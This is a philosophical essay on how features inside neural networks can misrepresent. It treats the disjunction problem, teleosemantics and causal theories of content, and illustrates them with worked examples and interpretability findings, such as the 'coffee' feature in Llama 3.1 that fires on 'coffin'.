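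If content is only a modelling tool, it is hard to say that a feature is wrong about a particular sentence. We judge how useful a description of the network is over many cases, and two equally useful descriptions can disagree about this one. Neuroscientists have had such a dispute over whether place cells represent where an animal is or where it intends to go. When predictions don't settle a dispute like this, there may, on this view, be no further fact that does. Cummins, writing in 1991, compared using content in theories of cognition to taking out a loan, which someone must eventually repay by saying what the representation relation is.

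Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a stronger realism. They think a network can generalise only by picking up regularities in its data, so training leaves real structure in the network that an explanation can match or miss. An explanation is faithful, on their account, if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations layer by layer, and agreement on the final outputs alone is not enough.

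Layer-by-layer matching does not by itself answer the 2025 theorem, because comparing "these two are the same" with a vector of numbers requires a map, and the question is which maps to allow. The link between structure and compression is more helpful. If we count the map's length as part of the explanation, a lookup table that lists a separate activation for every pair of inputs explains nothing, because it is longer than the behaviour it is meant to summarise. A rotation that works for every input is short by comparison. Counting length therefore gives a principled reason to prefer simple maps without requiring them to be linear, and it fits the finding that simpler maps become adequate as training proceeds. It is much less effective against parasite features, whose maps need only a few more numbers than a rotation. To exclude those, we have to know whether the network itself connects the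 two directions that the map joins.

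## Telling an error from a broader meaning

Even a direction that the network uses may respond to inputs that don't fit the label researchers have given it. For example, a feature labelled "horse" might fire on a cow. The network may have misclassified the cow as a horse, or the feature may mean something broader than "horse" that also applies to the cow. Both explanations are consistent with the same inputs making the feature fire, but only under the first is firing on the cow an error.

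Only a state with content can be wrong. Smoke in a forest means fire only if there is a fire, but the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing whether or not she is ill. Adams and Aizawa explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* that thoughts are like the sentence. According to causal theories, a state gets its content from what causes it. These theories start from relations like the one between smoke and fire, so they have to explain how a state can be false. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, accept that some kinds of belief might never be false, but think a theory goes too far if it makes all error impossible. If a feature could never be wrong, its content would only restate when it fires and could not help explain the network's failures.

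An error also differs from a lack of representation. Harding says that if a layer's activations carry no information about the subject's number, they don't represent it, so they don't misrepresent it either. In misrepresentation, the pattern of activations does carry the information, but the later layers process one activation as if the input had a label that it doesn't have.

### The best-correlated content

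Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, gave the disjunction problem its best-known form, and Dretske had discussed its essence a year earlier. As Fodor put it in 1987, a causal theory has to allow for two situations, even though the causes can be exactly the same in both. In one, a state means "A or B" and is true whether an A or a B causes it. In the other, the state means "A" and is false whenever a B causes it.

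Suppose that of 1,000 images, 100 show horses, 50 show cows at night, and the rest show neither. A feature fires on exactly the 150 images in the first two groups. Before we look at the feature, our uncertainty about whether an image shows a horse is 0.47 bits. If the feature doesn't fire, the image shows no horse, so no uncertainty remains. If it fires, the probability of a horse is 2/3, which leaves 0.92 bits. Since it fires on 15% of images, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.15 × 0.92 ≈ 0.14 bits. The feature therefore carries about 0.47 − 0.14 = 0.33 bits of information about whether an image shows a horse.

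| Candidate content | Images it is true of | Information carried | False firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 100 | 0.33 bits | 50 |
| Cow at night | 50 | 0.15 bits | 100 |
| Horse or cow at night | 150 | 0.61 bits | 0 |

A rule that picks the best-correlated content therefore picks "horse or cow at night", and the 50 errors no longer count as errors. This happens with every feature, because the information a feature carries about a property can't exceed the feature's entropy, here 0.61 bits. A property that is present exactly when the feature fires reaches that limit. The rule also doesn't give a unique answer, since the feature carries just as much information about "neither a horse nor a cow at night".

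Other statistical rules do allow errors. Suppose the feature fires on 90 of 100 horses and 50 of 100 cows at night, and a rule picks whichever property makes firing most probable. The probability of firing is 0.9 for horses, 0.5 for cows at night and 0.7 for the two together, so the rule picks "horse" and counts the 50 firings on cows as errors. But the rule should also consider causes inside the network. Some state of the previous layer always makes the feature fire, so by this rule the feature is about that state and not about horses. Philosophers call this the distality problem. Roche and Sober examined eight basic rules that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. They found none that solves both the disjunction problem and the distality problem, though some solve the first and others solve the second.

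To label an autoencoder's features, researchers often have a language model read texts on which a feature fires and write a description. They then score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activations on other texts. If a description gets a perfect score, it matches every activation on those texts, so none of them can count as an error.

### What an unexpected firing can mean

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue between the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, applies the problem to interpretability research. Wentworth imagines a network that removes noise from images and restores a dim picture of a cow as a picture of a horse. Researchers looking for a vector that is active if and only if horses are present would not recognise the network's real horse vector, because it also fires on cows at night.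 They might conclude that the vector has several unrelated meanings, when it means only "horse" and sometimes fires in error.

Petersen adds that it is too easy to call such a case an error if we supply the standard ourselves. Because we want an image classifier to find cats, we can say it is wrong when it labels a raccoon a cat. An account of content should explain how the network could be wrong by its own standard.

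When a feature fires on an input that doesn't fit its label, the firing may be an error, the feature may have several meanings, or the researcher may have mislabelled its one meaning. A reader of the dialogue points out that the autoencoder can also be at fault. Its "cat" feature might fire on raccoons because of how the autoencoder was trained, while the network's own cat detector does not. There may also be no error at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* observes that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of dogs when no dog is present, without giving them a false belief.

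In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt examined real cases in the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. They used public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and feature descriptions written by another language model. One feature in layer 29, described as "references to coffee", fires on the letters "coff", and so also on "coffin". The researchers had the model continue a sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the", with and without suppressing this feature. The model wrote about a coffin when the feature was left alone, but used other words, such as "casket", when it was suppressed.

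The most plausible explanation is that the label is wrong. If the feature meant "coffee" and had fired by mistake, we would expect it to bring coffee into the funeral, and suppressing it should have helped the model stay on the subject. Instead, the subject stayed the same and only the word changed, as we would expect if the feature concerns a string of letters. A feature labeled as being about Morocco behaved similarly. It fired on "morsel" and "morals", and steering it affected words containing "mor" in general. These examples are hand-picked, and Ronge and colleagues don't estimate how common such features are.

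Another feature, described as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", also fires when a text discusses exposure in photography. Suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a passage about cameras, which suggests that the feature tracks the word. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature combines several concepts, its description is bad, or steering failed. A feature described as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fires on "cup of poison" and "drank poison" but not on "coffee" by itself. The description is too narrow because it leaves out poison and too broad because it includes coffee by itself, so the firing on poison is not evidence that the model mistakes poison for wine.

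A feature with several meanings is not necessarily in error either. Another reader of the dialogue observes that a network could recognise objects perfectly with components such as "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", as long as it had enough of them. Suppose one feature fires on horses and submarines, and a second fires on horses and tarantulas. If the later layers identify a horse only when both fire, the first feature's firing on a submarine is not an error. Researchers have to look at how the later layers use a feature's output to tell this case from an error.

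### Errors as bad predictions

One reader's comment defines a horse feature's firing on a cow at night as a mistake if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal. Under this definition, the feature may well mean "horse or cow at night" if the observer expects a horse or a cow with equal probability. But an observer who confidently expects a horse is wrong if the light shows a cow.

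We can apply the test to the 150 images on which the feature fires, 100 of horses and 50 of cows. Suppose a network has to predict how each scene will look in good light, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the animal that appears. If it uses the feature to mean "horse or cow at night", it should give a horse a probability of 2/3, for an average loss of 0.92 bits. If it gives a horse a probability of 0.99, it is using the feature as a sign of a horse and mispredicts the cows. Its loss is then 6.64 bits on each cow and 2.22 bits on average.

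This is the strongest suggestion in the discussion because the two contents justify different predictions, even though both fit the causes of the firing equally well. The commenter prefers this suggestion to an account based on what the feature was selected to do, partly because we can be right or wrong about whether something is a star or a comet even if the difference has never mattered to our evolution.

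When a network makes a bad prediction, the feature might be right and the later layers might misuse it, so researchers have to show by intervention that the feature caused the bad prediction. Later layers may also correct a feature's mistake before it reaches the output. A single unexpected outcome is weak evidence of an error, because if a network correctly gives a horse a probability of 2/3 and a cow 1/3, the animal will still be a cow a third of the time.

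A more basic limit is that the test relies on what the network predicts. Petersen notes that when a language model writes that the earth is flat, it may be predicting the next words well. Likewise, if people often write "are" after "The key next to the cabinets", a model that gives "are" a high probability there may be predicting their text well. Whether its plural feature is in error then depends on whether the feature represents the grammar of the sentence or what people tend to write.

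### Learning, dependence and normal conditions

Philosophers have also tried to separate the causes that fix a state's content from those that don't. In 1981, Dretske proposed that only correlations during a learning period fix content. Suppose the training images included horses but no cows at night. During training, the probability of a horse given that the feature fired was 1, so the feature came to mean "horse". If it later fires on a cow at night, it misrepresents the cow as a horse. On this proposal, the feature's content depends only on the correlations that held during training, not on what training selected the feature to do.

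But the probability of "horse or cow at night" was also 1 during training, because every horse satisfies that description. The feature would have fired on a cow at night during training too, if it had been shown one. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a paper on Fodor and Dretske, argues that the appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible. Trained networks raise two further difficulties. Training rarely eliminates every mistake, and a single cow at night among the training images would be enough to stop the feature from meaning "horse". It is also unclear when the learning period ends. Harding notes, in discussing a related theory, that models go through pretraining and fine-tuning with different objectives, and that learning from examples in a prompt might count too.

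Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, does not appeal to history. He held that errors depend on correct uses but not the other way round, a relation called asymmetric dependence. A state means "horse" and not "horse or cow at night" if cows at night cause it only because horses do. If horses stopped causing it, cows at night would stop too, but if cows at night stopped causing it, horses would still cause it. This fits the plausible idea that people mistake cows for horses only because they have a way of recognising horses.

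In an artificial network, we can try to break these connections one at a time. Let *o* be 1 if an image contains a large four-legged outline, let *v* be 1 if horns or an udder are visible, and let the feature compute max(0, *o* − *v*). The feature fires on cows at night but not by day, and it fires on horses at any time. Suppose all the horses in the images appear by day.

- If we remove *o*, the feature stops firing on both animals.
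- If we subtract an input that is 1 at night, it stops firing on cows at night and still fires on horses.
- If we subtract an input that is 1 by day, it stops firing on horses and still fires on cows at night.

With the first two edits, the dependence looks asymmetric and the feature means "horse". The third edit suggests the opposite, although it adds one weight of the same size as the second. Researchers using Fodor's condition as a test would therefore have to decide which way of breaking a connection counts. Fodor could reply that the condition concerns laws and not edits to a particular network, but then we need another way to find out which law depends on which.

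Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, argue that Fodor fails to give conditions that are both sufficient for content and naturalistic, that is, stated without relying on notions like meaning. Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, adds that the problem arises both when laws connect several properties to one symbol and when they connect several symbols to one property. Autoencoders produce cases that look like the second kind. Ronge and colleagues found five features in layer 18 whose descriptions mention coffee or cafés. They listed ten terms to fit each description and compared how strongly the five features responded. The matching feature was the most active on only two of the five lists.

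A third proposal, which goes back to Dennis Stampe in 1977, counts only the causes that operate in normal conditions. A tree's rings show its age as long as the weather has been normal, since a very bad year may not produce a ring. Similarly, we could say that only firings in good light fix the horse feature's content. As a rule of thumb, this helps to tell an error from a broader meaning. The feature that fires on "coffin" does so in ordinary text, which counts in favour of a broader meaning. A feature that fires on cows only in the dark more plausibly means "horse".

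Defining a feature's meaning by what causes it in good conditions doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several objections, some of them from Fodor. If only horses cause the feature in good light, it might mean "horse in good light". If it does mean "horse" in good light, we still need a reason to think it keeps that meaning in the dark. And even in the best conditions, a horse causes the feature through a chain of earlier states, any of which could be what the feature represents instead. For a trained network, it is also hard to say which conditions are normal without simply excluding the ones in which the network goes wrong.

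### Letting a readout fix the content

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define a state's content by what someone can recover from it, not by what caused it. A readout π turns an activation *h* into a signal such as "snake", and a reference mapping π̄ gives the true signal for each input *x*. The activation represents π(*h*), and it misrepresents *x* if π(*h*) ≠ π̄(*x*). If a person sees a rope and reports a snake, the report is π(*h*), "rope" is π̄(*x*), and the brain activity misrepresents the rope as a snake.

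One advantage is that a state can have a content that its cause doesn't explain. Onoo and colleagues added noise to the activations of VGG19, an image-recognition network, and then searched for the image whose activations best matched the noisy ones. In the lower and middle layers, they recovered the original image accurately even when the noisy activations had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the originals. By their definition, all these activations represent the same image, although the image itself produces only one of them.

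But the definition allows errors only because the researcher has chosen π and π̄. If the readout translates firing as "horse", and the reference mapping picks out the images that show horses, the feature is wrong on 50 images. Changing the translation to "horse or cow at night", and the reference mapping to match, removes all the errors. Baker and colleagues' example of face-like objects shows the same dependence. A powerful decoder might separate the brain's responses to these objects from its responses to faces, while a linear one confuses some of them.

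Onoo and colleagues require the readout to distinguish signals, but it only has to be right about two inputs with different true signals. A readout that translates firing as "taken by a left-handed photographer" would pass if it were right about one image by a left-handed photographer and one by someone else. The feature would then misrepresent the photographer in every image where the translation fails. To rule this out, we need a reason to prefer one readout, and the best candidate is the readout the network itself uses.

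### Moving the state towards the truth

Harding tries to respect how the network reads its own activations. Her test for error uses what she calls a modify intervention, which moves an activation towards a chosen label. As in her test for use, probes stand in for the later layers. If *q* gives the probabilities of the labels we want, an edit *a* must satisfy

D(*q* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) < D(*q* ‖ *g*(*h*)) for every successful probe *g* that is a plausible reader

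and must leave the predictions about other properties nearly unchanged. A correct intervention is a modify intervention that moves the activation towards the true label. The activation misrepresents the property if a correct intervention makes the output better by the task's measure.

Suppose a probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.1 for "The key next to the cabinets". Its divergence from the true label is −log₂ 0.1, or 3.32 bits. If an edit to the activation raises the probability to 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.32 bits. If the model then gives "is" a higher probability than before, the original activation misrepresented the subject's number. Likewise, if BERT rejected the sentence about waltzes because it represented "waltzes" as a verb, moving the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

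Researchers often copy in an activation from another input instead. Harding explains that this is a poor substitute because it shows what would have happened if the component had been in the state that the other input produces. That state is correct only if the other activation doesn't misrepresent its own input, which the researcher has to assume.

The definition also counts some correct representations as errors. In the earlier network with the score *n* + 2*r*, *n* was correctly −1 for "key", but *r* = +1 for "cabinets" outweighed it. Changing *n* to −3 raises a probe's confidence that the subject is singular and lowers the score to −1, so the network chooses "is". This edit satisfies both parts of Harding's test, although the real fault was the weight on the other noun. A simple fix is to also require that the probes gave the wrong label before the edit, which fits her informal description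 of misrepresentation.

The choice of label is a harder problem. Suppose a network is shown a cow at night and captions the picture "horse". One researcher uses the labels "horse" and "not a horse", moves the activation towards "not a horse", and gets the caption "cow". The output has improved, so the activation counts as wrong. Another researcher uses the labels "horse or cow at night" and "neither", and finds nothing to correct because the probes already give the true label. The result also depends on the task. If the network only had to warn a driver about large animals on the road, moving the activation towards "not a horse" would bring no improvement.

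The test can still reject a label the researcher chooses. If the "coff" feature meant "coffee", then suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral should have improved the output. Suppressing it only replaced one suitable word with another. Ronge and colleagues did not check what else their edit changed, so this only approximates Harding's test, but the result counts against "coffee".

Harding's control condition could help compare the two remaining labels. To test "horse" while controlling for "horse or cow at night", we need an edit that changes the first reading from yes to no and leaves the second at yes. No edit to the feature alone can do this, since it fires in the same way on both animals. The edit could be possible if the whole activation contains other information that separates them. If it doesn't, Harding would accept that it is indeterminate which of the two properties the activation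 represents. So the test can show that a network goes wrong relative to a label and a task, but it doesn't determine which label and task to use.

### An algorithm with the mistake built in

The same problem affects contents based on causal role. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that almost implements the algorithm for hierarchical equality, in which *B*₂ records whether the last two objects are the same. For one pair of different objects, the network enters the state it normally enters when they are the same, and gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that it misrepresents the pair, but the network perfectly implements another algorithm, whose version of *B*₂ has this exception built in. Under that algorithm, the network is never wrong about that variable.

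Suppose that in the small hand-built network from earlier, the unit *h*₃, which should respond when *x*₃ is greater than *x*₄, is broken and always gives zero. The network now treats (1, 0) as a matching pair and gives the wrong answer on 4 of the 16 possible inputs. The original algorithm agrees with the network on the other 12, but an algorithm in which *B*₂* is 1 whenever *x*₃ ≥ *x*₄ agrees with it on all 16. Judged by causal role alone, the network correctly represents that the third number is at least as large as the fourth.

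Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation is possible only if we can sometimes prefer a less accurate algorithm. They suggest that we might prefer the original algorithm because it may be simpler, because simpler algorithms may generally predict more, or because the network may belong to a larger system that treats the network's wrong answers as errors and tends to correct them.

Simplicity helps when mistakes are rare and irregular. With 20 kinds of object there are 400 ordered pairs, and a rule with an exception for one of them is clearly more complicated than "the same". Simplicity helps less in the broken network, where "at least as large as" is about as simple as "equal to". New inputs would be more informative here. If the network also accepts larger numbers such as 5 and 3, but not 3 and 5, "at least as large as" better describes what it does.

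When mistakes are systematic, preferring simpler descriptions can favour the broader meaning. Suppose we want the shortest exact description of when the horse feature fires. If we start with "horse", we also have to list which 50 of the other 900 images it fires on, which takes about 275 bits. Adding "or cow at night" is much shorter. The longer label also correctly predicts that the feature will fire on the next cow at night, so prediction favours it too. A rule that rewards only compact and accurate descriptions of firing would therefore make every regular mistake part of the meaning, and regular mistakes are usually the ones researchers most want to explain.

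Most people would still say that the broken network makes errors, because *h*₃ was supposed to respond to (1, 0). That judgement relies on what the unit was for, which is not part of its present causal role.

### Whether representation requires the possibility of error

Some philosophers would avoid the difficulty by dropping the requirement that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves it out of the four conditions he considers jointly sufficient for a state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

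Harding holds that misrepresentation helps to explain failure. Yetman replies that neither correct nor incorrect representation explains anything on its own. A traveller with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if he always holds the compass the wrong way round, and a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do as well as anyone if she stays on them. Yetman also argues that knowledge can't be false, since nobody can know something untrue, yet we wouldn't want to deny that it is representational.

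He is right that we can't infer an error from a failure, or accuracy from a success. The network with the score *n* + 2*r*, for example, fails although it has the subject's number right. But his examples don't show that a representation could exist without being able to be wrong. To describe the second map, he has to say that it depicts most of the city incorrectly, so its content can be wrong. And we can blame the first traveller rather than the map only because we know what would make the map inaccurate. The condition requires that a representation could be wrong, and an inaccurate map can still serve someone well.

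The argument from knowledge has a similar answer. If someone believes that the tank is half full and it is, the belief may count as knowledge. The same belief could have occurred with an empty tank, and then it would have been false. Harding's condition applies to beliefs in general, so it doesn't matter that we reserve the word "knowledge" for true ones.

Without the condition, Yetman's account also makes it hard to determine which content a feature has. The horse feature carries information about "horse" and more about "horse or cow at night". If the network exploits it to produce robust behaviour, that behaviour relates to both. Since his four conditions are meant to be sufficient, the feature seems to represent both. When it fires on a cow at night, it is then wrong as a representation of "horse" but right as a representation of "horse or cow at night". Yetman might accept this, since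 he sets aside the question of what language models represent. But then a researcher can't use his conditions to determine whether the network made a mistake.

Yetman's objection to tying representation to a single task is more helpful. He argues that a map of Toronto should explain how someone gets around the whole city, not just one trip. Likewise, a feature's content should help explain what the network does across many tasks. If the network captions the cow "horse" and also draws a saddle on it when asked for a rider, the content "horse" explains both responses. "Horse or cow at night" explains why the feature fired, but not why the network added a saddle.

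## Functions that come from training or from deployment

A heart that cannot pump blood is defective, because pumping blood is its function. We make the same kind of judgement when we say that the broken unit *h*₃ makes errors. Teleosemantics is a family of theories meant to justify such judgements about internal states. In these theories, a state's content depends on its function, or on the function of the system that produces or uses it.

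Most defenders of teleosemantics also hold that functions come from history, a combination that *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) calls the standard version. On this etiological view, a part's function is the effect that explains why selection preserved parts of its type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, a part can have a function that it is unable to perform. The function therefore sets a standard that the part can fail to meet. This standard is descriptive because it follows from what past hearts did and does not imply that anyone ought to do anything.

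In 1973, Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) repeats a well-known counterexample, a leaking hose that keeps emitting gas because the gas poisons everyone who comes close enough to repair it. Similarly, if a unit in a network computes max(0, *x*) and gives zero on every input, no error signal passes back through it, so training usually leaves it as it is. The unit keeps outputting zero because it outputs zero, but nobody would call that its function. Persisting because of an effect is not enough for a function, so etiological theories require a more specific process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback.

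### What a frog's signal means

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In its habitat such things are usually flies, which are food for the frog. The signal in its visual system might mean "fly", "frog food" or "something small, dark and moving". If someone flicks a pellet past the frog, the signal is accurate only if it means the last of these.

In Ruth Millikan's theory (1984), what a signal means depends on its consumer, the system that uses it. The consumer of the frog's signal is the system for catching prey, whose function is to feed the frog. When this system helped ancestral frogs survive, it did so because there was food where they snapped. For Millikan, the signal therefore means that there is frog food. She calls such conditions "Normal", capitalized because the word does not refer to frequency. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, explains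 that a condition is Normal if it is of a type that held on occasions of ancestral success and helps to explain that success.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, generalizes the idea. A consumer whose purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B. R then means the condition C under which B brings about E. Vervet monkeys, for example, look up when they hear one kind of alarm call. Looking up helps when there is an eagle, so the call means "eagle". Papineau supposes that most of these calls are false alarms set off by clouds or aeroplanes. They would still mean "eagle", because the monkeys benefit from looking up only when there is a real eagle. A rule that assigns the call the content it correlates with best would give the wrong answer.

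Papineau, unlike Millikan, starts by giving contents to desires, whose purpose is to bring about certain results. He then takes a belief's content to be the condition under which acting on it would satisfy the desire. This is hard to apply to a network with no obvious desires, but he also allows a consumer to have a narrower job, such as building a representation of a whole object from signals about its edges. Those signals mean "edge" because the consumer treats them in ways appropriate to edges. The later layers of a network could be consumers in this sense.

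Karen Neander instead bases the meaning of a perceptual state on the mechanism that produces it. The state means whatever that mechanism acquired the function of responding to. The frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog had, so the signal means roughly "something small, dark and moving". The visual system also responds to light on the retina, but Neander does not count the light as part of what the signal means, because responding to it was only a way of responding to the object. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, may snap at an experimenter's hand, which is an error under her theory.

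On Shea's account, internal states get their contents from the way they help the whole system perform its task functions. An outcome is a task function if it is robust and comes from either intentional design or a stabilising process. It is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions. The stabilising process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the survival of an individual organism.

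Shea's example is a machine that moves along a line to a power source at location *T*. One register, *r*, correlates with the machine's position, and another, *t*, with the position of the power source. The machine computes the difference δ = *t* − *r*, uses it to set the speed of its wheels, and stops when δ is zero. If reaching *T* has kept the machine running, or feedback has taught it to go there, then reaching *T* is a task function. The two correlations explain how the machine reaches *T*. If noise disturbs *r* and the machine stops somewhere else, *r* misrepresents the machine's position.

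Shea calls the theory varitel semantics. It allows for various kinds of function and exploitable relation, including correlation and the way a map's structure corresponds to that of a territory. In a short statement of the theory, Shea writes that such accounts apply equally to deep neural networks.

### Gradient descent as selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training meets the historical requirement because it retains weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection retains traits that increase fitness. We can follow this in a small example. Suppose a feature *n* is +1 or −1, and the network gives a plural verb the probability σ(*wn*), where *w* is a weight and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the verb in the text. Gradient descent changes *w* a little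 after each sentence, in the direction that lowers the loss. If the feature agrees with the verb in a share *p* of the sentences, so that +1 goes with a plural verb and −1 with a singular one, the average change is

Δ*w* = η(*p* − σ(*w*))

where η is the size of the steps. If *p* is 0.9 and *w* starts at zero, the average change is 0.4η. As *w* grows the changes get smaller, and they average zero when σ(*w*) is 0.9, at *w* = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If something then knocked *w* down to 1, the average change would be about +0.17η, and training would bring it back. The loss therefore both increases the weight and holds it in place, and it does so because the feature carries information about the verb. If the feature carried none, *p* would be 0.5 and *w* would stay around zero.

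Training retains the weights that produce activations of a certain type and the weights that use them, but not the activations themselves, which last only for the input that produces them. An individual activation can get its function from those weights, much as a single alarm call gets its function from the monkeys' mechanisms for making and answering such calls.

The example also shows how producer and consumer depend on each other. The error signal that reaches the weights computing *n* is proportional to *w*. If *w* is exactly zero, nothing reads the feature, and the error signal does not change how the network produces it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a related objection, that selection can fix a state's content only if the system already has an organisation that uses the state. If so, teleosemantics explains what content such states have, but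 not how the system came to use them. The problem is less serious for trained networks, because random initial weights already read every feature slightly, though not usefully, and we can follow how training turns this into an organised use.

Natural selection works on random mutations, whereas gradient descent computes which small change would lower the loss and makes it. Gradient descent also usually trains just one network, with no population of competitors. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) says that the random initial weights supply the variation, and that training amplifies the useful patterns in them. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts gradient descent as cumulative selection and says that allowing a biased search does "little harm". Goldstein and Levinstein also think the difference between the two processes is irrelevant to teleosemantics, because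 either one gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

They are probably right that randomness doesn't matter. A part's function depends on its effects explaining why it is there, and in the example the feature's agreement with the verb explains the size of *w*. On Shea's theory, the question doesn't arise, because learning from feedback confers functions directly, whether or not it resembles evolution. This shows that training can confer functions, but it doesn't follow that every feature in a trained network has one, just as not every sound an animal's organs make has one.

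### Evidence about why a feature persisted

Removing a feature from a finished network tests whether the network uses it now. An etiological claim is about the past, so it needs evidence that training kept the feature because its information lowered the loss.

One test is to train two copies of a network from the same checkpoint, a set of weights saved partway through training, on the same data in the same order. In one copy, the researcher removes the information about number from a layer's activations at every training step, before they reach later layers. If training had been maintaining the feature because of that information, the weights that produce the feature should now drift or stop improving. If they develop as they do in the other copy, something else was maintaining them. As in any test of use, the researcher has to remove all of the information about number and nothing else,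 and also has to check whether the network rebuilds it by another route.

Checkpoints also show the order of events. If the later layers begin to depend on a direction before it becomes easy to decode, that supports the idea that their use of it drove its growth, though the order alone doesn't prove it. Wang and colleagues found this order for most of the concepts they tracked in Pythia.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned addition modulo a number, which works like adding hours on a clock face. It first memorised the training examples, so its accuracy was 100% on them but low on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had a general method and did well on new sums too. It then lost the parts that did the memorising. Training evidently kept one mechanism and discarded another, though both gave correct answers on the training examples. The accuracy figures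 alone do not show which information in the surviving mechanism explains why it survived.

Changing the training data addresses that question more directly. In the small example, suppose researchers continue training on sentences where *n* agrees with the verb only half the time. The average change in *w* becomes η(0.5 − σ(*w*)), which pulls the weight from 2.2 back towards zero. This would be good evidence that agreement with the verb had kept it high. Goldstein and Levinstein also report on a model that learned to play the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, yet the model played equally well in those games. What training had strengthened was therefore not tied to the openings the model had seen, which bears on how broad the content of its features could be.

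A feature can also survive as a by-product, like the thumping of the heart. In the network with two coordinates for tense and number, the later part ignored tense. If training had never rewarded the tense coordinate for anything, it has no etiological function, even if a probe can read it accurately. If it helped at an earlier stage and then fell out of use, it resembles an emu's wing. The wing no longer has the function of flight according to etiological theories that consider only recent selection.

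### When the stages of training disagree

Language models are usually pre-trained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned for a narrower purpose, and the two stages can favour different uses of the same feature. Suppose *n* is +1 when the noun nearest the verb is plural and −1 when it is singular. In the pre-training text, *n* agrees with the writer's verb 90% of the time, so *w* settles at 2.2. A developer then fine-tunes the model to correct grammar, using mostly sentences like "The key next to the cabinets", in which the nearest noun differs in number from the subject. If *n* agrees with the correct verb in only 30% of the fine-tuning sentences, *w* settles at ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85. A plural nearest noun now makes the model more likely to choose a singular verb.

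After pre-training, the consumer of this feature succeeded when a plural verb was due, so on a consumer-based theory +1 meant "plural verb due". After fine-tuning, the consumer succeeds when a singular verb is due, so +1 now means "singular verb due". The producer has not changed, so on Neander's theory the feature could mean "plural noun nearby" throughout. Labels based on Neander's theory are therefore safer to carry over from the pre-trained model to the fine-tuned one.

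We also have to decide which part of a system's history determines its functions. Shea calls his account a "very modern history" theory, because recent learning within one individual can create a function whatever evolution favoured. In his example, a rat learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain, and pressing the lever becomes a task function even though it does nothing for the rat's survival. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning can give a network new functions that conflict with the old ones. Shea accepts that representational explanations are weaker when different sources of function give a system different functions.

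Many features will change little in fine-tuning. The average change in *w* is zero if the weight is already at its best value, but also if the new task never involves the feature. To tell these cases apart, researchers could alter the weight and continue fine-tuning. If training restores the weight, fine-tuning is maintaining the feature, much as natural selection maintains an organ by removing harmful mutations. If the weight keeps its altered value, the feature's function comes only from pre-training, and a strict theory of recent selection might imply that the feature has lost that function.

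In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, doesn't change the model's weights, but a state it produces could still get a function from the mechanism that does the learning. Shea gives the example of infants who learn to recognise a new person's face without any feedback. The infant's new state has the function of tracking that person because evolution gave the learning mechanism the function of tracking individuals by their faces. If pre-training selected a mechanism for picking up patterns in prompts, a state that tracks the meaning of an invented word might get its function in the same way.

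However, the ability to learn from prompts is very general. Classical conditioning is also general, and Shea warns that we can infer from the learning mechanism's function only that a new association should track something useful. The association's function becomes more specific when feedback stabilises the behaviour it guides. Examples in a prompt usually give no feedback on the model's own answers. A user's corrections during a conversation do provide feedback, which could plausibly give some of the model's states a more specific function until the conversation ends.

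### Water birds and water

Suppose a classifier learns from 1,000 images, 500 of water birds over water and 500 of land birds over land. One feature, *s*, responds to the shape of the bird, and another, *g*, responds to the background. Each is +1 on the images of water birds and −1 on the rest. The network gives "water bird" the probability σ(*w*ₛ*s* + *w*_g*g*), with both weights starting at zero. Since *s* and *g* are equal on every image, the two weights change by the same amount at every step, so the history of the weights fits "water bird" and "water background" equally well.

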